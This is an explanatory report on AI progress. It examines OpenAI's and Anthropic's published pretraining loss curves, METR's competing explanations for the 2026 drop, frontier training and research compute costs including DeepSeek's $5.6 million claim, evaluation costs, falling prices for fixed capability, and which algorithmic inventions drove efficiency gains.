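The sevenfold figure is uncertain. The second line covers less than a year, and METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The first line also averages over a very uneven period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, which is more than the fitted line falls in three years. After that, the loss of OpenAI's main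 models hardly fell. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, and that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026.

The run behind GPT-4.5 lowered the loss to a level that OpenAI's main models did not reach until 2026, which counts against the claim that bigger runs had stopped working. It isn't known whether the loss fell by as much as OpenAI had expected. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) interprets the data as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, and that seems right for the series as a whole. But the slowdown that sceptics noticed in 2024 was real. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for almost three years as of December 2025.

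### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The most ordinary explanation is that delayed work arrived all at once. gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, proposes it in *gw's Shortform* and complains that METR should have included it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix the problems, apply the accumulated research and then do one or more larger training runs on existing computing capacity. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version of that model, fits this account because it credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, among other areas.

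If gw is right, February 2026 was partly a correction. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to a loss of 0.80 in late 2026 falls by about 0.05 a year, which is over twice METR's earlier rate and less than a third of its later one. This rate may be a better guide to the long-run pace than either of METR's. gw offers this explanation only as a null hypothesis.

A second explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research. One plausible mechanism is automated work on training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past data improvements are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training on different versions of the data and comparing the results. Such a speed-up could continue or grow, whereas a backlog of delayed research runs out.

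The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though. If a large training run takes three or four months, OpenAI must have settled the main methods for a March 2026 model in 2025, when agents were weaker. AI help could explain the later part of the steep stretch more easily than its start. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a future burst of discoveries in training algorithms, which could come as early as 2027.

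People have also attributed a speed-up in Anthropic's capability scores in late 2025 to coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in 2026, doubts this because OpenAI's scores had already sped up in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. Since each company's scores sped up only once, and by a similar factor, nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. Reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have not yet gone through it. If nostalgebraist is right about the scores, though, there is one less reason to think that AI-assisted research was already speeding up progress.

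Some of the bend could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi's post raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a file is 300 tokens long under the old tokenizer and 270 under the new one. An older model with a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 273 on the file. A newer model that predicts the file equally well has the same total loss, but divided over 270 tokens it is 1.01 per token, which is 0.10 higher.

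The 10% difference in length is only an illustration. Longer tokens would make newer models look worse and could hide progress between 2023 and 2025, in which case the earlier line would be too flat and the factor of seven too large. Token length could have produced the 2026 drop only if later models switched to shorter tokens. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token would remove the problem.

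A change in the mix of training data is harder to correct for. The test set is all code, so if OpenAI put more code into its recent training data, or code more like its own, loss on it would fall faster than loss on text in general. Patel and Han had the same difficulty when they trained small models on every combination of each year's best public training recipe and each year's best public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they decided that loss on a fixed dataset would not be a fair comparison, and used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

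In Patel and Han's experiments, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. These runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, because large models have capacity to spare for mediocre text. The study therefore makes it plausible that data had an effect at OpenAI, but it doesn't measure how large that effect was.

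Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole chart is an artefact of measurement. thezvi, who reports this concern, considers it possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. A small sample matters less here than in a poll, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually hard file raises all the scores together. It could still skew the comparison if a few files happen to suit the newest models. Results on several unrelated test sets would show whether that had happened.

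### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who wrote it, led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The curve also shows loss falling over time. According to Techkoll's summary, METR thinks Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Part of the contrast may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

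One would expect this if much of the steep drop in OpenAI's loss came from catching up after a pause. A company that never paused would have a smaller backlog to release, so its curve would bend less. But if Anthropic's loss really did fall faster in 2026, a pause at OpenAI can't fully explain the change, and something common to both companies, such as larger clusters of chips or AI help with research, must account for the rest. The two companies used different test data, so the levels of their curves aren't comparable and don't show which company has the better base model.

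### Why capability scores did not bend

METR finds no break in February 2026 in either the Epoch index or its own METR Capability Index, although capability scores might be expected to accelerate if base models began to improve several times as fast that month. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

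In Techkoll's account, they suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts the next token, which the loss measures, and in how effectively the model uses many output tokens, for instance to plan a solution or check its work. Both capability indices let models write at length, so better use of output tokens can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between these two abilities.

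This accounts well for 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI's loss was flat and its scores rose quickly, but less well for 2026. The loss then fell much faster while total progress continued at a steady rate, so if the explanation is right, gains from longer output must have slowed at about the same time. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but the note is an untested hypothesis. The drop in loss may also have been partly an effect of the code-heavy test, in which case there was less general improvement for the indices to measure.

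Models with similar pretraining losses can differ widely in capability. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch capability index and o3 scored 149. Before progress accelerated in 2024, the highest score on the index rose by about 8 points a year, so a 22-point gain would have taken more than two and a half years.

Lorica writes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. It's hard to say how much because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and larger amounts of inference compute all arrived within the same few months. The chart shows base-model loss, which none of these changes can affect, so the similar losses of GPT-4o and o3 don't mean that the later training was ineffective.

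Ranking models by loss can produce the opposite order from ranking them by capability score. The table combines the model losses OpenAI measured with scores on the Epoch index, including Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 126 |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | 152 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower, close to GPT-5.5 | about 138 |

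GPT-4.5 predicted code better than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 scored 14 points higher. This also explains much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, when its competitors had gained more from training after pretraining than it had from a larger pretraining run.

Even within pretraining, equal falls in loss can have unequal effects. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right token from 60% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 0.41, but the right token was already the model's first choice. If the probability instead rises from 45% to 55%, and one wrong token has all the remaining probability, the loss falls by 0.20, but the model's first choice changes from wrong to right.

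The link could weaken further if developers adopt limits based on loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. A company could shift its perplexity figure in subtler ways by changing the tokenizer or the training data, or by training models to predict several tokens at once. It might have good engineering reasons for these changes, so it would be hard to tell whether it was cheating.

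### Progress per year and return per dollar

Both companies plot loss against date. Such a chart can refute the claim that pretraining has permanently plateaued, and OpenAI's does so unless the measurement is badly wrong. Because the charts don't include spending, they can't show whether returns to spending diminished.

OpenAI's chart would look the same whether the steep stretch came from more compute or better methods. If the pretraining run behind GPT-6.2 Astra used a hundred times as much compute as the one behind GPT-5.2, the steep stretch would be roughly what a scaling law predicts, with each improvement costing more than the last. If the two runs used the same compute, better methods would account for the whole fall, and the return per dollar would have jumped. The companies' total spending rose a great deal over these years, but that doesn't show how much went into any one pretraining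 run.

Even with the compute figures, one would need to know the test set's irreducible loss. Larsen and colleagues list this unknown among four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. The value of the irreducible loss greatly affects how much compute a further improvement requires. The table estimates the compute needed to reduce loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 with unchanged methods. It uses the compute exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula, which describes general text and may not hold for code.

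| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.80 | Compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 4 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 12 times |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 65 times |

The same drop on the chart could therefore represent either 4 or 65 times as much compute. If the curve flattens in future, that might only mean there is little left to predict in the code.

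OpenAI has plotted loss against training compute before, in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The loss was measured on a sample of the company's own code, and a curve fitted to much smaller runs accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The chart gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, but it was a direct test of a scaling law at the frontier. Raschka would like to see the new data plotted the same way. With a few smaller runs for each generation of methods, such a plot could show how much of OpenAI's gains came from more compute and how much from better training methods.

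## What frontier training and research cost

Developers seldom publish what a model cost to train, even when they publish its loss or benchmark scores. Outsiders usually estimate the cost from the number of chips, how long they ran and the hourly cost of each chip. Since early 2026, stock market filings have also shown some developers' total spending on computing.

### Pricing a training run

The simplest method uses rental prices. If 10,000 chips run for 100 days, that is 24 million chip-hours, and at $2 an hour the run costs $48 million. When the number of chip-hours is unknown, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost from the training compute:

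$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Even when the training compute is known exactly, these two ranges make the highest cost estimate almost five times the lowest.

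Rental prices are a poor guide when a developer owns its chips or has a private deal with a cloud company. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore also calculated an amortised cost, which charges a run only for the value that its hardware loses while the run is going on. Hardware loses value mainly because better chips come out. They assume that it keeps about 72% of its value after each year, which gives this approximation:

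$$\text{amortised cost} \approx 0.32 \times V \times T$$

V is the hardware's value when training starts, and T is the length of the run in years. If a cluster cost $800 million and its chips had been on the market for two years when training began, V would be about $420 million, and a three-month run would use up about $34 million of that. Energy is a separate cost, calculated from the chips' power draw, the overhead for cooling and the local price of electricity.

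Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, was $40 million. The amortised cost is more useful for judging whether a model was worth training, while the purchase price better indicates how much capital a newcomer needs.

### Growth of 2.4 times a year

Cottier and colleagues applied the amortised method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. They found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The growth rate rose to a factor of about three a year when they left out models trained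 on Google's own chips, whose cost is uncertain because Google doesn't sell them.

On average, the processors that do the training calculations made up 44% of the amortised cost. Other server parts made up 29%, the network connecting the servers 17%, and energy 9%. These figures leave out the data centre building and the cost of acquiring training data.

These estimates also leave out staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, hardware for 47–64% and energy for only 2–6%. The staff figures are rough because they rely on contributor lists and typical industry pay. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors, compared with 25 for GPT-3, but hardware spending had grown so much that the staff share hardly changed.

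If training costs grow 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they reach about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. This is the basis for the forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by then. Small differences in the growth rate compound over nearly four years, so the lower end of its interval gives about $560 million and the upper end about $2.3 billion.

GPT-4.5 is a partial check on this trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values for all three give a cost of about $390 million. If renting the chips for GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million, twice the amortised figure, growth of 2.4 times a year would bring the cost to about $440 million by GPT-4.5's release. The middle estimate is close to that, but the low and high values give $130 million and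 $1.2 billion.

The same figures cast doubt on the outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5 that Mertens and colleagues used in their comparison of published models. Even 100,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed for 165 days would perform only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. At realistic utilisation, the middle values give a little over 2 × 10²⁶. If Epoch AI is right about the cluster, Mertens and colleagues attributed too much of the gain at the frontier to compute.

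Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier GPT generations had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $80 million to $370 million. A developer can therefore release a much better model without a more expensive final training run, though it may still spend far more on finding out how to train the model.

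### Company budgets

Total spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of single training runs did. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

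OpenAI still appears to spend more than Anthropic. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. The investment research site Sacra puts Anthropic's expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for the year would be about $29 billion.

Some of Anthropic's increase reflects higher prices. According to the company's amended prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, the quarter's compute would have cost about $8.2 billion under multi-year contracts instead of $9.9 billion. Demand may be part of the reason for the higher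 prices, since the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The filings also list commitments to future spending, which are much larger than the costs and easy to confuse with them. Anthropic's October prospectus listed commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An amended version a week later gave a total of about $895 billion, including deals signed after September. Some of these contracts last up to 20 years, and most of the money will go on capacity that Anthropic has not yet used. Still, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that such plans far exceed the leading developers' current profits, so staying at the frontier now depends on raising outside capital as well as covering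 annual costs.

### Research or customers

A large compute budget can reflect customer demand rather than expensive research. Developers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers, and a company whose sales triple may need far more computing power even if it does no more research than before. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, so customers could account for much of its extra compute.

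The expense line in Anthropic's accounts covers more than serving customers, so outsiders can't determine the cost of research from it. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, roughly estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 totaled about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion, or about 42%, went on training models. The total comes from company projections made near the end of the year.

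OpenAI's 2024 figures are more detailed but have similar weaknesses. They come from documents the company showed investors that September, before the last quarter had begun. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a larger expense. Epoch AI assumed the full expense was $2 billion, spread over two years, which brings research and training to $5 billion. By that estimate, nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development. The $1.8 billion excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI models in its own products.

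The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings state research compute directly. The filings are therefore better evidence than the press reports, though they cover much smaller companies.

### Final runs and everything before them

Denain and Wu compared each company's spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind its released models. They included models released up to one quarter after the spending period, because developers pay for a model before they release it.

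| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's share changes little under different assumptions about research compute. Final runs would account for 12% if research and training cost $4 billion instead of $5 billion, and 8% if they cost $6 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because some of the $141 million was spent on research for those models.

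The rest of the money paid for small-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Some of it will have gone towards later models, so the released models did not each cost ten times their final run. The share is also measured in dollars, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because chips running experiments spend more time idle between jobs or after a crash.

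Failed experiments belong in the cost of progress because nobody knows beforehand which ones will fail. Suppose a developer tests ten ideas at $5 million each, finds one that works and uses it in a $50 million final run. The improvement costs $100 million in total. If only one idea in 20 then works, the next improvement costs $150 million, even though the final run is no larger. This kind of diminishing return doesn't show up in the costs of final runs alone.

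Hiring more researchers can't easily make up for a shortage of chips. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is wasted if nobody has an idea worth testing. Research budgets now also include fast-growing spending on AI agents that help write and run experiments.

A competitor that learns which idea worked can skip the failures, and in the example it would pay $50 million instead of $100 million. This suggests that companies behind the frontier would spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question, especially since the estimates have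 wide margins of error.

These shares also help in judging the forecast of billion-dollar runs. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion in 2026 went on research, and a tenth of that on final runs, the company would have $2.5 billion for final runs, enough for a single run above $1 billion. But it might choose to spend the money on something else, as it did with GPT-5, when it could have afforded a larger final run.

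### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for $5.576 million. The following month it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that R1's reasoning training had cost only $294,000. Both figures assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

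| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The figure for V3 is plausible. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To perform that many operations in 2.66 million chip-hours, the chips would need to average about 23% of the peak speed that Denain and Wu assume for DeepSeek's low-precision arithmetic, which is well within the normal range.

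But $5.6 million is the rental value of the computing time for one successful run. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes staff costs. If V3's final run made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at the other three companies, the total for research compute would be between $25 million and $58 million.

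DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips for a little under two months. Buying the cluster would have cost about $120 million, assuming $30,000 per chip plus the allowances that Cottier and colleagues make for servers and networking, so a newcomer could not have entered the field with $5.6 million of equipment. The $294,000 for R1 is even less representative of the full cost because it excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. Someone else could download V3 for free and start from there, but DeepSeek had to train it first.

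The fair comparison for DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million is the final training run of a similar model, such as GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would cost about $17 million to $85 million at V3's cost per operation. DeepSeek therefore seems to have trained a strong model for several times less than OpenAI had, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. Comparing the $5.6 million with an American company's annual budget of billions makes the difference look hundreds of times larger, because that budget covers all of the company's research and, often, the cost of serving its customers.

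### The cost of testing models

Developers also pay to test their models throughout training and at the end. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues, for example, each progress check required 16,000 solutions.

Reasoning models have made testing more expensive because their scores depend on how much the tester spends. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles in December 2024, the model scored 75.7% at a low-compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. A tester who could afford only the low setting would have underestimated the model's ability.

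Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks that each cost $2 to run, and the tester runs each one five times to reduce the effect of chance. Testing one model then costs $5,000. With 100 times as much reasoning on every task, it would cost $500,000, and testing ten models a year would cost $5 million. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, likewise suggests that thorough and timely evaluation may cost on the order of millions of dollars a year.

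The price of a given capability falls quickly once a frontier model has it, so an evaluator could save most of the cost of an evaluation by waiting a year. Cottier's concern is that by then many people would already have cheap access to the capability the evaluator was supposed to warn about.

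## Efficiency gains and the falling price of a given capability

The price of any fixed level of performance fell even as the leading developers' budgets grew. Estimates of the decline range from about twofold to more than tenfold a year, partly because some researchers track the cheapest model that can do a given job and others track the whole market.

### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks on many different models. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software issues). Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on each test. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied these counts by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, which they recovered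 from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

Here s is the model's score and t is the date in years, so β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main analysis leaves out any model if an earlier model had a higher score and a lower price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
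| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in the price of a given capability as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result rests on only 13 observations and is compatible with no fall.

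The open-weight column helps separate the effect of better technology on prices from that of shrinking profit margins. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Hardware price-performance improved about 1.4 times a year, and dividing 4.6 by this leaves about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to the estimated rate for pretraining. But Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation, which needs a stronger model to copy.

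Epoch AI's estimate is higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks over three years, according to the summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics and 7 to 10 a year on games such as chess puzzles. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

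The decline is fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall by a factor of 75 a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. One possible reason is that the first company to offer a capability can charge a premium until others match it. *The Price of Progress* reports a similar pattern, with prices falling by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7 in the lowest. The average rate a study finds therefore depends on how many recent achievements it includes. Prices don't always fall smoothly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

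Some of the savings come from shorter reasoning. In an example from Epoch AI, scoring 27% on FrontierMath took o4-mini about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Studies that look only at the price per token miss this kind of saving, but they can also overstate the decline in cost, because a reasoning model with cheap tokens may use many more of them. *The Price of Progress* gives this overstatement as one reason it found much slower declines than an early 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

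Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline in a dataset of 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, but the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell.

Token counts can't explain the whole disagreement, since Epoch AI and Gundlach's team also measured the cost of complete answers. The choice of models probably matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included open-weight models that were not the best value, the estimated yearly fall in price on GPQA shrank from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 1.2, and the interval around that estimate included no fall. Buyers can save a great deal by promptly switching to the cheapest adequate model, but may save little if they buy a typical one.

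Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Dropping benchmarks with signs of contamination (models may have seen the questions in training) hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate of 0.73.

### Why the frontier still gets more expensive

The cost of running the best available model on the same three benchmarks *rose* by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, according to *The Price of Progress*. This range is rough because only a few models set a new record on each benchmark.

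The price of a given capability can fall while the price of the best available capability rises. Suppose the best model does a task for $1, and a year later a model of the same quality does it for 10 cents. The new best model does the task better but needs 50 times as much computation as the 10-cent model, so it costs $5. Someone satisfied with the old quality now pays 90% less, while someone who always wants the best model pays five times as much.

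Some of the progress on benchmarks reflects higher spending on each answer. Among the best-value models, the log-odds of a right answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at a constant cost. On the AIME problems, holding cost constant lowered the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved AIME results without directly raising the cost of an answer.

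Fortune (2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities saw AI buyers splitting into a few technology-heavy firms that can afford frontier AI and the rest of the economy, which uses "everyday" AI.

### Which inventions made training more efficient

Training has also become more efficient. In image classification, Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, using data from hundreds of published models, that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If the gain applied equally at every scale, a lab with a small budget would have benefited as much as OpenAI.

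Hans Gundlach also led *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study that tried to find the inventions behind this figure. The researchers first took a small modern transformer and replaced parts of it one at a time with older versions, including the rule that adjusts the parameters, the way the network encodes word order, and the normalisation that keeps its internal signals at a steady size. They then measured how much compute each version of the model needed to reach the same loss.

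Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, gave 21.7. But a direct comparison showed that the LSTM needed only 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, so the improvements partly overlapped. Published estimates for three other advances raise the total to about 76:

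- mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token (2 times)
- better training data (3 times)
- better tokenizers (1.6 times)

That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

The gap shrinks if some inventions work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the compute developers used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77.

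This follows from a difference in scaling exponents. Suppose the reducible loss is aC⁻ᵖ for the LSTM and bC⁻ᑫ for the transformer, where q is larger than p. If the transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute C while using only C/f, then:

$$b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-q} = a\,C^{-p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

f is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and grows with scale if the transformer's is larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs rises by 63% a year when compute grows 4.1 times a year, or about 2.2 times for every tenfold increase in compute. A transformer without four of the later improvements had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so those improvements seem to help by a similar factor at every scale.

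Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data also gives a larger efficiency gain in large runs, because the split recommended by Kaplan's earlier rule moves further from the optimum as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published scaling laws, assuming that developers followed Kaplan's rule first and Chinchilla's afterwards. The table gives their reconstruction for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size they use for 2023.

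| Improvement | Factor | Share of the log gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are of the logarithm of the total gain because the individual gains multiply. The transformer and Chinchilla's rule together account for 88% of the log gain, and without them developers would have gained only a factor of 2.6. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is still 6.5 times as large as the total. Better data could explain some of the difference, especially since Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from models in their small runs.

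### Why large budgets gain more

On these figures, a developer whose training runs grew along with the frontier gained a factor of thousands in efficiency from better algorithms. A developer whose runs stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained a factor of only about 20 in a decade, less than the factor of 32 that Gundlach and colleagues expect from hardware over the same period. Small laboratories used the same transformer, but at their scale it had a smaller advantage over what it replaced.

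Scale-dependent improvements also make research more expensive, because a laboratory that can't afford large tests may discard a method that would greatly help a frontier model.

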